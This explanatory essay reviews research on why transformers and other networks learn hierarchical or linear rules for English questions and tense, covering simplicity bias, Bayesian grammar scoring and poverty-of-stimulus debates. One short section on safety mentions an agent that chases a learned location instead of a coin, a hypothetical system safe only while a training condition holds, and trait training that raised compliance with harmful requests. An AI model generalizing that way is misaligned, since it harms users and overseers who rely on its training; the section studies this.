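# Simplicity bias as an explanation of why transformers learn hierarchical rather than linear rules of syntax

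## Two rules that fit the same sentences

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models. In one line of experiments, researchers train small transformers on sentences that fit two rules of grammar equally well, a hierarchical rule based on phrase structure and a linear rule based on word order. They then test the networks on sentences where the two rules give different results. Under some conditions the networks follow the hierarchical rule, although nothing in their design refers to phrases. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the rule with the shorter description.

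The standard example is the English yes-or-no question. A speaker turns "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving one of its two auxiliary verbs, "does" or "do", to the front. The hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. That is "does", because "do" belongs to the relative clause "that do wait", which modifies "the dogs". The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which is also "does". Both rules therefore produce "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?"

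In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the relative clause belongs to the subject this time, so its auxiliary, "doesn't", comes before the main auxiliary, "does". The hierarchical rule gives the question "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical. Both sentences come from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which makes the fullest case for the simplicity explanation.

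A second task, tense reinflection, is to put a past-tense sentence into the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb would have the same form whether its subject was singular or plural, but in the present tense it must be either "swims" or "swim". Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra", which gives "my zebra by the yaks swims". Under the linear rule, the verb agrees with the most recent noun, "yaks", which gives "my zebra by the yaks swim". If there were only one yak, both rules would give "swims".

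*Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) points out that a network might front the right auxiliary because of some quirk of the question data, such as the frequency of certain word sequences. A general preference for hierarchical rules should show up in both tasks, so each task is a check on the other.

### The experimental recipe

Most later work reuses the data sets that McCoy and colleagues built. A program generates sentences from a small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of about seventy words. In the version that Ahuja and colleagues use, the training set for each of the two tasks holds 50,000 transformation pairs (a statement and its question, or a past-tense sentence and its present-tense form) and 50,000 identity pairs, in which the network only has to copy the input. A marker word at the end of the input distinguishes the two jobs. For question formation,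 the sentence types fall out like this:

| Sentence type | Copy it | Turn it into a question |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause: "My walrus does move" | training | training |
| Relative clause on the object: "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" | training | training |
| Relative clause on the subject: "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" | training | generalization set only |

Every question in training therefore fits both rules, which makes the training set ambiguous. The copying task exposes the network to sentences of the third type (center-embedded sentences, where a clause separates the subject from its verb) without showing how to turn them into questions. Otherwise, the network might fail at test time only because the sentence type was unfamiliar. Similarly, in the tense data, sentences whose subject and most recent noun differ in number appear only as past-tense copies,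 because past-tense verbs don't show agreement.

The question data are ambiguous about which auxiliary to front, but they still contain other signs of phrase structure. McCoy and colleagues give the example "my walrus by the yaks does read", where "does" agrees with "walrus" rather than the nearer "yaks". A network that has to copy or predict such sentences gets indirect evidence about English that is unrelated to how questions are formed.

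The first of two test sets contains new ambiguous examples (1,000 in Ahuja and colleagues' version) and measures in-distribution accuracy. The second, the generalization set, contains 10,000 examples on which the rules disagree, and only the hierarchical answer counts as correct. For questions, McCoy and colleagues left out of this set any sentence whose two auxiliaries are the same word, because the output would not show which one had moved. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could pick the right one by matching it to the number of the subject.

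The usual measure for questions in the generalization set is first-word accuracy, the share of test sentences for which the network's question begins with the right auxiliary. The rest of the question may still be wrong, but requiring the whole sentence to match is too strict. In preliminary runs, McCoy and colleagues found that most networks rarely produced the exact output of either rule because they cut sentences short or swapped similar words. Most of their networks began with one of the two candidate auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a low score points to the linear rule rather than general confusion. For tense reinflection, the corresponding measure is main-verb accuracy, the share of test sentences in which the main verb is correct, such as "swims" rather than "swim" in the zebra sentence.

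A network that follows the linear rule perfectly scores 100% in distribution, because the rule gives the correct answer on ambiguous sentences. It scores 0% on the generalization set, which contains only sentences where the rule gives the wrong answer. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) measures hierarchical learning by accuracy on the generalization set because in-distribution accuracy cannot distinguish the two kinds of learner. A score of 0% reflects systematic error, since guessing between the two auxiliaries would give about 50%.

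### Networks, steps and seeds

A transformer language model is a stack of layers that takes in a sequence of tokens (here, whole words) and outputs a probability for each word that could come next. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer computes a new vector, or list of numbers, for every word by blending the previous layer's vectors for that word and the words before it. An attention head sets the proportions of the blend, and each layer runs several heads in parallel. For question formation, Ahuja and colleagues use six layers of eight heads, 48 in all, in a model with 18 million adjustable weights. The design has no built-in tree structure, and the vector for a word can draw on any earlier word, near or far.

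A training step is a small adjustment of the weights that makes the correct words in a handful of examples a little more probable. Ahuja and colleagues train for 300,000 steps with eight examples per step, or 24 passes through the 100,000 training pairs.

The seed is the random number that sets a training run's starting weights and the order of its examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can learn different rules, so a single run is weak evidence. Ahuja and colleagues average over five seeds, and Qin and colleagues use fifty.

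Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with two learners who see a blue triangle and hear it called a "blick". One concludes that "blick" means triangle, the other that it means blue object, and the example supports both. Since any finite set of examples fits more than one generalization, every learner that generalizes has some inductive bias. The open question is what bias transformers have and where it comes from.

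### Simple in what language?

Ahuja and colleagues argue that transformers trained to predict every word of the sequence, including the input sentence, learn the hierarchical rule because the hierarchical account of the whole data set is simpler. They concede that this sounds backwards. "Front the first auxiliary" is short and requires no knowledge of sentence structure, while "front the auxiliary of the main clause" requires finding the main clause. A simplicity explanation can overcome this first impression only if it specifies exactly what is being described and in which language.

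The usual tool for this is the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states its simplest form: among the available hypotheses *H* for some data *D*, choose the one that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. The second is the number of bits needed to write down the data given the hypothesis, which equals $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$ for a hypothesis that assigns probabilities. A hypothesis that predicts the data well makes this second term small. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the principle a formalization of Occam's razor, because a more complicated hypothesis is justified only if it saves at least as many bits on the data as it adds to the first term.

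Suppose first that *D* is only the opening word of each of the 50,000 training questions, with the statements already given. The data set has four auxiliaries: "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". Guessing evenly among them takes 2 bits per question, or 100,000 bits in total. Either rule reduces this to zero, so the second term is the same for both, however many ambiguous questions one adds, and only the length of the rule matters. The linear rule is probably shorter, because it requires a scan for an auxiliary, while the hierarchical rule also requires some way of parsing.

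Suppose instead that *D* is the whole training set, including statements. The hypothesis now has to be a grammar that generates whole sentences. The same kinds of phrase can appear in different places in these sentences, as when "by the yaks" follows either the subject or the object. A phrase-structure grammar can describe such a phrase once and use it in both positions. A grammar that proceeds strictly from left to right has to keep track of its position in the sentence, and may need a separate copy of the phrase's description for each place. McCoy and colleagues had already observed that a hierarchical grammar represents this kind of reuse more efficiently. Once the grammar contains phrases, the hierarchical rule for questions adds little complexity, because the grammar already has the means to find the main clause. The same principle can therefore favour either the linear or the hierarchical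 rule, depending on the choice of *D*.

Grünwald also stresses that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The hierarchical rule is about as short as the linear one if the language has a ready-made symbol for "main clause", but long if the language can only refer to the next word. This dependence is limited by a theorem that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the length of the data. The constant becomes negligible with enough data, but Grünwald warns that with small samples the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the description language's syntax. Two short rules of grammar could easily differ in length by less than this constant.

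No one has specified the description language for a neural network. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, note that researchers can choose any prior probability distribution over a transformer's weights, and that this choice determines which solutions count as short. Researchers have therefore used several measures of simplicity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work that equates simplicity with low sensitivity, meaning that small changes to the input rarely change the output, and other work that equates it with the shortest program in RASP, a programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer. Ahuja and colleagues measure the simplicity of grammars instead, using a prior that favours those with fewer symbols and rules.

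Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward the hypothesis with the shorter description, under a stated way of measuring description length. The measure has to be stated because researchers more often use simplicity to explain the opposite behaviour, in which networks rely on shortcuts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) discusses an image classifier that separates water birds from land birds. Water in the background is an easy cue, and a network that relies on it fails when a water bird stands on land. In the paper's theory, a learner gives up such a shortcut for a more complex feature only when there is enough data for the feature's better predictions to outweigh its added complexity. Fronting the first auxiliary looks like a shortcut of this kind, and the hierarchical rule predicts ambiguous questions no better. Someone who knew only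 that networks prefer simple functions could therefore have predicted, with equal confidence, that they would learn the linear rule.

### What each account predicts

If simplicity is the explanation, the rule a network learns should depend on which description of the whole data is shorter. One test is to train on sentences for which a hierarchical grammar is no longer the shortest description. The preference for the hierarchical rule should then disappear. Another is to train the network to predict only the question and not the input sentence. The preference should then weaken, because there is less text for a phrase-structure grammar to compress. Changing the seed alters neither description, so differences between seeds need another explanation.

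On the architectural account, the rule a network learns depends on its built-in structure, so changing the architecture while keeping the data fixed should change the rule. McCoy and colleagues argued for this view after comparing networks that process a sentence word by word with networks whose computations follow its parse tree. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) pursue a milder version by giving the transformer a stack, the last-in-first-out memory that many parsing algorithms use to keep track of unfinished phrases. A plain transformer has neither a tree nor a stack, so if it still learns the hierarchical rule, the architectural explanation must lie in some less obvious feature of its design.

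Training dynamics offer another explanation, in which the rule a network follows depends on how long it trains and the path its training takes. If so, the same network trained on the same data should follow different rules at different steps, even while its in-distribution accuracy stays flat. Murty and colleagues favor this explanation and attribute earlier reports of failure partly to researchers stopping training too soon. Description length alone might predict which rule a network eventually settles on, but it doesn't explain why the network would first follow the other rule for thousands of steps.

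Explanations based on simplicity, architecture and training data are harder to separate than they look. DuSell and Cotterell remark that simplicity is "always relative to the learner's parameterization". If a rule's simplicity depends on how briefly the network itself can encode it, changing the architecture also changes which rules are simple. Qin and colleagues mainly credit the training data, especially the share of center-embedded sentences, but changing the sentences also changes which grammar describes the data most briefly. For the simplicity explanation to add anything to the other two, researchers must choose a measure of simplicity before training the network and use it to predict correctly which rule the network will learn.

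### Why a question about walruses matters

The two rules are a small, controlled example of the general problem of predicting how a model behaves where its training data leave the answer open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both rules, "get the coin" and "go to that spot", had fitted the training equally well.

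*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the problem more precisely. Let *E* be any condition that holds throughout training and fails afterwards, and call a system "saferous" if it is safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. Training on safe responses is then also training on saferous ones. The linear rule for questions is analogous, with *E* being the absence of a relative clause before the main verb.

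It is still hard to predict which generalization a large model will adopt. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained language models toward one trait at a time and measured how the others changed. Training for cooperation, for instance, raised compliance with harmful requests. When they asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to predict such side effects, its forecasts had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the results of fine-tuning on example responses.

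*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) sets out the conjecture that human feedback, though flawed, may be close enough to what people intend that the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to it. A simplicity bias would then correct the errors in the feedback. With a large model, it is hard to list the competing hypotheses, let alone measure their description lengths. Question formation is easier to study because experimenters know two of the candidates in advance, have 10,000 sentences that distinguish them, and can retrain the network from scratch fifty times.

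## 1965 to 2011: how children choose the rule, and a Bayesian answer

Children learning English face the same choice between the two rules, and linguists argued for decades about how they make it before anyone tested a transformer on the problem. From 1965 onward, Noam Chomsky used question formation to argue that part of our knowledge of grammar is innate. The simplicity explanation grew out of a reply to that argument.

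### The poverty of the stimulus

Nearly all the questions a child hears fit both rules. "The man was hungry" becomes "Was the man hungry?" whether the child fronts the first auxiliary (the linear rule) or the main auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). To tell the rules apart, the child would have to hear a question like "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", and Chomsky thought it "quite possible for a person to go through life without having heard any" such example. He also held that a neutral scientist would try the linear rule first because it is simpler, so simplicity did not seem to explain why children choose the hierarchical rule.

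Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, lay out the argument as a chain of claims. For questions, it runs as follows:

1. Children say "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" and not "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"
2. To behave this way, they must have grasped the hierarchical rule.
3. No one could reasonably arrive at that rule from the speech children hear, taken on its own.
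4. So children have some more abstract knowledge that narrows the choice, namely that rules of syntax refer to phrases.
5. They could not have learned this abstract knowledge, or not before they knew the rule for questions.
6. So the abstract knowledge is innate.

Chomsky had a strong form of innate knowledge in mind. In a 1980 passage that Perfors and colleagues quote, he suggested that the mind's notation for linguistic rules "does not permit the formulation of the property leftmost". A child with that notation could not even consider the linear rule.

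Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, elicited yes-or-no questions from thirty children aged three to five to test which kind of rule children use. They then ran one experiment on the children's errors and another to see whether the children were generalizing from the meaning of noun phrases instead of their structure. They concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules".

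That may be a little too strong. Perfors and colleagues point out that the children didn't make the error the linear rule predicts, but that children do make mistakes that are harder to interpret, such as "Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?" The child has added an extra "is" at the front, but because both auxiliaries are "is", nobody can tell which one the child copied. In 2008, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine avoided this problem by testing six- and seven-year-olds with other auxiliaries. They occasionally heard questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?", in which the missing "can" is the one from the relative clause. So children strongly favor the hierarchical rule but sometimes produce the errors that the linear rule predicts.

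### Is the evidence really missing?

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, challenged the claim that children lack the data. They complained that writers on the subject had mixed together more than a dozen observations, from the speed of language learning to the slips of the tongue that children overhear, without stating an argument. They picked out the version of the argument they thought strongest, which holds that children learn facts about their language without ever encountering the crucial evidence.

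Pullum and Scholz credited Geoffrey Sampson with noticing a logical problem in this version. If a linguist proves a fact about English by citing English sentences, then the evidence exists, and a child could have heard it. Pullum and Scholz therefore weakened the claim to say that the evidence exists but is so rare that some children never hear it. Only counting can settle how rare it is, and they argued that linguists had not done that work. None of the four published cases they examined held up. They concluded that this argument had not yet established innate linguistic knowledge, not that such knowledge is a myth.

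Legate and Yang estimated that the deciding kind of question makes up 0.045% to 0.068% of the sentences in two collections of recorded conversations with children, as Perfors and colleagues report. That is roughly one sentence in 1,500 to 2,200. Legate and Yang compared this with the evidence available for other rules that children master at about the same age, and judged it probably too little. But it is hard to say how much would be enough without specifying how the child learns, and the comparison leaves out indirect evidence, meaning sentences of other kinds that bear on the rule.

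In *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lewis and Elman (2001) trained a simple recurrent network on sentences from an artificial grammar. Such a network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the words so far. The training data included simple questions but none with a relative clause on the subject, so the network had only indirect evidence about how to form those. It still gave "Is the boy who is smoking hungry?" a higher probability than similar ungrammatical sequences. On this view, a child could get the questions right from word statistics without learning either rule.

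Reali and Christiansen, in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, looked for such statistics in real speech to children. A model that knew only how often one word follows another picked the grammatical question in 96 of 100 test pairs. Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, repeated the test after labeling "who" and "that" in relative clauses separately from other uses of those words. Accuracy fell to 69%, and on a harder set of sentences the same change reduced it from 87% to 20%. Much of the model's success had come from the coincidence that "who is" also often begins a question, as in "Who is there?"

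### Scoring whole grammars

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2006), in *Poverty of the Stimulus?*, accepted that speakers have a grammar with explicit structure and asked whether a child could learn what kind of structure it is. Because a child has to learn all the constructions of a language together, they compared whole grammars rather than single rules, judging each grammar by how well it accounts for everything the child hears. The right treatment of questions might then follow from the choice of grammar. They were disputing the claim that children could not learn the abstract principle before the specific rule (step 5 above).

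A grammar in this sense is a list of rewriting rules. Each rule replaces a nonterminal, an abstract symbol such as NP for "noun phrase", with other nonterminals or with word categories such as det (determiner), n (noun), v (verb) and prep (preposition). One starts from the symbol S and keeps rewriting until only word categories are left. The fuller 2011 study compares four types of grammar, and three lines are enough to illustrate each:

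| Context-free | Regular | Flat | One-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → NP v | S → det A | S → det n v | S → det S or n S |
| NP → det n or det n PP | A → n B | S → det n prep det n v | S → prep S or v S |
| PP → prep NP | B → v or prep S | S → det n prep det n prep det n v | S → det, n, prep or v |

A context-free grammar allows any mix of symbols on the right side of a rule, so phrases can contain other phrases. In a regular grammar, each rule produces one word category, optionally followed by a single nonterminal, so the sentence grows from left to right. The flat grammar is a memorized list of sentence types. The one-state grammar lets any category follow any other, so it generates "the walrus moves" but also "moves the the".

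The example context-free and regular grammars generate the same sentences, including "the walrus by the yaks moves", but they group the words differently. In the context-free grammar, "the walrus by the yaks" is a unit. The regular grammar starts a new S after the preposition, so its unit is "the yaks moves". Perfors and colleagues call a grammar hierarchical only if its phrases are coherent chunks that can appear in different places in a sentence, so only the context-free type qualifies.

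To score a grammar *G* on data *D*, they use Bayes' rule:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\,p(G)$$

The left side is the posterior probability of the grammar. The prior, *p(G)*, is higher for simpler grammars, and the likelihood, *p(D | G)*, is higher for grammars that predict the data better. All types of grammar start out equally probable, so the learner has no initial preference for phrase structure. Taking negative logarithms turns the formula into the two-part description length from the previous section, with the grammar as the hypothesis. Ahuja and colleagues later applied the same kind of scoring to transformer training data.

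The 2006 version of the prior treats a grammar as the outcome of a series of random choices:

$$p(G) = p(n)\,p(P)\prod_{i=1}^{P} p(N_i)\left(\frac{1}{V}\right)^{N_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of nonterminals, *P* the number of rules, *N*ᵢ the number of symbols on the right-hand side of rule *i*, and *V* the number of symbols to choose from. The terms *p(n)*, *p(P)* and *p(N*ᵢ*)* are geometric distributions with parameter 0.5, which means that every additional nonterminal, rule or right-hand symbol halves the probability. Filling each right-hand position with a particular symbol costs another factor of *V*. In bits, the complexity of the grammar comes to

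$$-\log_2 p(G) = n + P + \sum_{i=1}^{P} N_i\,(1+\log_2 V)$$

Regular grammars get a slightly smaller penalty because their rules must begin with a word category, which leaves fewer options for that position and makes *V* smaller there. The 2011 version counts the rules separately for each nonterminal and adds a penalty for the precision of the rules' probabilities.

The probability of each way of generating a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the rules used. The likelihood of the sentence is the sum of these products, and the likelihood of the corpus is the product of the likelihoods of its sentences. The probabilities a grammar assigns to sentences must add up to one, so a permissive grammar, which assigns some probability to many sentences that nobody says, has less left for the sentences in the data.

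### A worked example

In the miniature language of the table, the regular grammar is about as short as the context-free one, because a full noun phrase only ever comes before the verb. Suppose instead that sentences consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and that a noun phrase is a pronoun (pro), a bare noun or a determiner with a noun. There are nine such sentence types. The context-free grammar is

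```
S  → NP v NP
NP → pro | n | det n
```

where the vertical bar separates alternative rules. The regular grammar is

```
S → pro A | n A | det B
B → n A
A → v C
C → pro | n | det D
D → n
```

The lines for S and B describe the noun phrase before the verb, and those for C and D describe it all over again after the verb. The grammar can't use the same lines twice, because once it has finished a noun phrase it needs to know whether a verb comes next or the sentence is over. Its only record of that is the current nonterminal. The 2006 prior gives these costs:

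| Grammar | Nonterminals | Rules | Right-hand symbols | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 2 | 4 | 7 | 31 |
| Regular | 5 | 9 | 15 | 66 |
| Flat | 1 | 9 | 33 | 109 |

If the data contain all nine sentence types once, each grammar can give each type a probability of 1/9, so the likelihoods are equal and the context-free grammar is preferred because it is simpler. With less data, the preference can reverse. For a learner who has heard only "pro v pro" and "n v n", memorizing the two takes about 21 bits, including the likelihood, while a context-free grammar with only the rules it needs takes about 26.

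The same duplication occurs on a larger scale in the real grammars. Perfors and colleagues print a sample of the noun-phrase rules from each grammar. In the context-free grammar, a single rule, NP → NP PP, attaches a prepositional phrase to any noun phrase. The regular grammar needs seven rules to do this and another seven to attach a relative clause. The sample has ten rules for the context-free grammar and 28 for the regular one.

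### The scores

The data come from recordings of a child known as Adam, from age two years three months to five years two months. Perfors and colleagues replaced each word in the adults' sentences with its category. They dropped ungrammatical sentences and the most complex constructions, such as conjunctions and sentential complements, which left 21,671 sentences of 2,336 types. To vary the amount of evidence, they formed six levels based on how often each type occurs, from Level 1, which includes only types that occur at least 500 times, to Level 6, which includes all of them.

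They hand-wrote two context-free and three regular grammars, each balancing simplicity and fit differently. For each level, they kept only the rules a grammar needed to parse every sentence at that level. The scores below are natural logarithms of the posterior, so the one closest to zero is best.

| Level (minimum frequency) | Sentence types | Flat | One-state | Best regular | Best context-free |
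|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (500) | 8 | **−116** | −130 | −138 | −182 |
| 2 (100) | 37 | −764 | **−476** | −573 | −551 |
| 3 (50) | 67 | −1,480 | **−764** | −875 | −856 |
| 4 (10) | 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | **−2,730** |
| 5 (5) | 465 | −13,466 | −6,034 | −4,772 | **−4,649** |
| 6 (all) | 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | **−27,678** |

When the data contain only eight short sentence types, memorizing them is best. The context-free grammar becomes the best option at Level 4, where the data first include phrases nested inside phrases and the same kind of phrase in several positions. From Level 1 to Level 6, the smaller context-free grammar grows from 17 rules to 69, while the regular grammar that does best on the full data grows from 15 to 169.

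At Level 6 that regular grammar fits the data better, by 415 units, but the context-free grammar is simpler by 516. It therefore scores 101 higher overall, which makes it e¹⁰¹ times more probable. This result depends on which context-free grammar is used. The smaller of the two scores −28,139, below the best regular grammar. The larger one scores higher because it adds non-recursive versions of some recursive rules, so it wastes less probability on deeply nested sentences.

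A better regular grammar might also exist. Perfors and colleagues looked for one by merging and simplifying the rules of their own grammars, which widened the context-free grammar's lead to 311. They also ran an automatic search from scratch, which found none that scored better than −28,414. Any better context-free grammar they missed could only increase the lead.

They also split the recordings by age. A context-free grammar scores best at every stage, even on the first hour of conversation. They warn against concluding that a two-year-old could work this out in an hour, because their learner is given the category of every word, can parse every sentence, and can search the space of grammars effectively. It can also represent context-free grammars from the outset, though it has no built-in preference for them.

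Perfors and colleagues grant that a very different measure of simplicity would probably give different results. This doesn't undermine their reply to Chomsky, because his argument depends on it being implausible that any reasonable learner could find the hierarchical rule without innate help. One reasonable learner that finds it is enough to answer him. But explaining what a particular network learns requires a measure of simplicity that matches that network's biases.

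### What happens to questions

Adam's data include "Eagles that are alive can fly" but no question of the form "Can eagles that are alive fly?" Both context-free grammars can still generate such questions. Simple questions supply a rule for an auxiliary followed by a noun phrase and the rest of the verb phrase, and statements supply noun phrases that contain relative clauses. Both use the symbol NP, so the grammars need no extra rule to put a noun phrase with a relative clause into a question.

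None of the regular grammars can generate the question. The largest has separate nonterminals for noun phrases with relative clauses, and in the data these come only before an ordinary verb phrase or the end of the sentence. For this grammar to allow a bare verb like "fly" after them, the data would have to include exactly the questions that Chomsky said were missing. In the two smaller regular grammars, "fly" would have to come directly after the adjective "alive", and no sentence in the data has that sequence.

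### Counting types instead of tokens

All of these scores count each sentence type once, however often Adam heard it. When Perfors and colleagues counted every occurrence instead, the result reversed, and the best regular grammar scored higher (−135,704) than the best context-free grammar (−145,729). Counting every occurrence makes the data almost ten times larger without adding new sentence types. This gives the likelihood far more weight relative to the prior, which favors the regular grammars because they fit the data better.

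One defense is that linguists normally judge a grammar by which sentences it allows and leave their frequency to other factors. Perfors and colleagues also offer a more principled defense. People probably retrieve "How's it going?" from memory rather than construct it each time they say it, and a retrieved sentence isn't new evidence about the grammar. The 2011 paper therefore adds a memory component to the model, using adaptor grammars. The usual picture is a restaurant where each table stands for one use of the grammar and the customers at the table are repetitions from memory. Seating all sentences of one type together amounts to counting types, while giving every sentence its own table amounts to counting tokens. The learner can choose any arrangement in between, and looks for the one that makes the data most probable.

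There are too many arrangements to try them all, so Perfors and colleagues ran eight partial searches of 1,000 steps each. The best context-free grammar again scored higher, at −133,659 against −133,958 for the best regular one. The search also accepted 35% of the proposed steps toward counting types and only 9% toward counting tokens. This is decent support for their choice, though the search was approximate and the lead was 299 on scores above 130,000 in magnitude. They concede that a child may need a disposition to attend to types, and that it is hard to say whether it would be specific to language. The same issue arises for neural networks, because the standard training loss of a language model counts every repetition.

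### Phrases without a rule about phrases

Berwick and colleagues welcome the finding that regular grammars are inadequate for English, but deny that it answers Chomsky. A grammar can build all its sentences out of phrases and still contain the rule "front the first auxiliary", which does not refer to phrases. Conversely, a rule such as "swap the noun phrase and the verb phrase" refers to phrases even if each sentence is just a flat row of them. The scores bear only on whether sentences have phrase structure, not on whether the rules use it.

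They describe the comparison needed, which would give a regular and a context-free grammar question rules that either do or don't depend on structure, and score the four combinations. They consider the outcome open because a rule that derives questions from statements can shorten a grammar enormously, which raises the prior, but may also generate many sentences that nobody says, which lowers the likelihood.

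Berwick and colleagues add that a theory of questions has to explain what questions mean. "Can eagles that fly eat?" can be used to ask whether eagles that fly can eat, but not whether eagles that can fly eat, although that would also be a sensible question. Speakers know which statement each question corresponds to, and a grammar that only separates grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones doesn't represent this knowledge.

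Perfors and colleagues give a partial answer. Their grammars contain no rule that moves an auxiliary; they generate statements and questions separately. Such a grammar needs extra rules to produce the linear pattern. For example, "Are eagles that alive can fly?" contains "that alive", a relative clause with no auxiliary. When Perfors and colleagues added the minimum number of rules required, the prior fell because there were more rules, and the likelihood fell because the new rules predicted sentences that never occur in the data. So among grammars of this kind, simplicity counts against the linear pattern for questions.

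The Bayesian answer no longer works if the grammar can include an instruction to front one of a statement's auxiliaries. "The first auxiliary" and "the auxiliary of the main clause" might then take about the same number of symbols to write, and the ambiguous questions fit both. Perfors and colleagues expect that any reasonable way of learning rules over phrases would produce structure-dependent ones. Berwick and colleagues reply that the word "reasonable" then hides the constraint Chomsky wanted to explain. This objection is more serious for a transformer trained on question formation than for these grammars, because the transformer has to turn a given statement into the matching question.

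## 2018 to 2022: recurrent networks and transformers take the linear rule

In 2007, Robert Frank and Donald Mathis trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. Their results were hard to interpret because the networks' behavior depended heavily on which auxiliaries the sentence contained, which neither the linear nor the hierarchical rule predicts. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained far more networks, including newer kinds, on the same task.

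Each network has an encoder and a decoder. Like Lewis and Elman's network, the encoder keeps a running summary of the statement in a vector. The decoder starts from the final summary and writes the question one word at a time. McCoy and colleagues compared three ways of updating the summary. A simple recurrent network (SRN) recomputes all of it at every word, while a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a long short-term memory (LSTM) have gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. They trained each kind with and without attention, which lets the decoder look back at the encoder's earlier summaries.

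They trained each of these six designs with 100 random seeds on each of two artificial languages, for a total of 1,200 networks. One language had the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which go with any subject. The other had "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject and so provide extra evidence of phrase structure. All six designs fronted the main auxiliary more often in the language with agreement, but only the GRU with attention strongly preferred it. The GRU without attention fronted the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time. Results also varied by seed. Most LSTMs with attention scored low, but one was almost perfect.

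McCoy and colleagues took the GRU result as evidence against the strong form of Chomsky's argument. Nothing restricted this network to hierarchical rules, yet it usually picked the right auxiliary without having seen the questions that distinguish hierarchical from linear rules. They left open the weaker claim that a learner needs a hierarchical bias, since nobody knew what biases these networks had.

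The result looks weaker when the complete questions are considered. The GRUs with attention fronted the main auxiliary and removed it from its old position in only 3% of their outputs. In 24%, they fronted the main auxiliary but deleted the other one, turning "his newt who can giggle could swim" into "could his newt who giggle could swim". A network that does this has hardly learned to move the main auxiliary. In another 21%, they fronted the main auxiliary and deleted nothing, a mistake children often make too.

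McCoy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from the encoder's final vector. These worked well for all the GRU and LSTM designs, including those that nearly always fronted the first auxiliary. So those networks encoded the information the hierarchical rule requires, even though they followed the linear rule.

### Why the trees had to be correct

For their 2020 paper, McCoy and colleagues trained over 3,500 networks and added tense reinflection as a second task. They distinguished two kinds of attention. Location-based attention, which the 2018 networks used, weights each position in the input without using the encoder's summary of that position. With content-based attention, the weights depend on a comparison between the decoder's state and each of the encoder's summaries. The table gives the median accuracy on the generalization set across 100 seeds.

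| Network | Questions (first word) | Tense (main verb) |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, location-based attention | 43% | 0% |
| SRN, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 1% | 0% |
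| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 5% | 5% |
| GRU with brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, uniform trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network, correct trees | **99%** | **94%** |

The SRN without attention is missing because it failed even in distribution, mostly by confusing words of the same category.

Two of the word-by-word designs favored the main auxiliary for questions, but both scored 0% on tense, so they had no general preference for hierarchical rules. Their results on questions were also unreliable, since the scores of the SRN with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the seed.

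Details with no obvious connection to grammar also changed the outcome. A GRU keeps the numbers in its summary between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory can grow without limit. McCoy and colleagues suspected that unbounded memory makes it easier to count words, and so to keep track of linear position. Bounding the LSTM's memory raised its accuracy on questions from 5% to 43%, and removing the bound from the GRU lowered its accuracy from 78% to 54%.

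The tree network was the only one to generalize hierarchically on both tasks. Its encoder follows the sentence's parse tree, merging the vectors of two neighboring words or phrases into a vector for the larger phrase until one vector covers the whole sentence. Its decoder then splits each phrase's vector in two until it reaches single words. The network also produced 69% of the unseen questions entirely correctly, while every other design scored close to zero.

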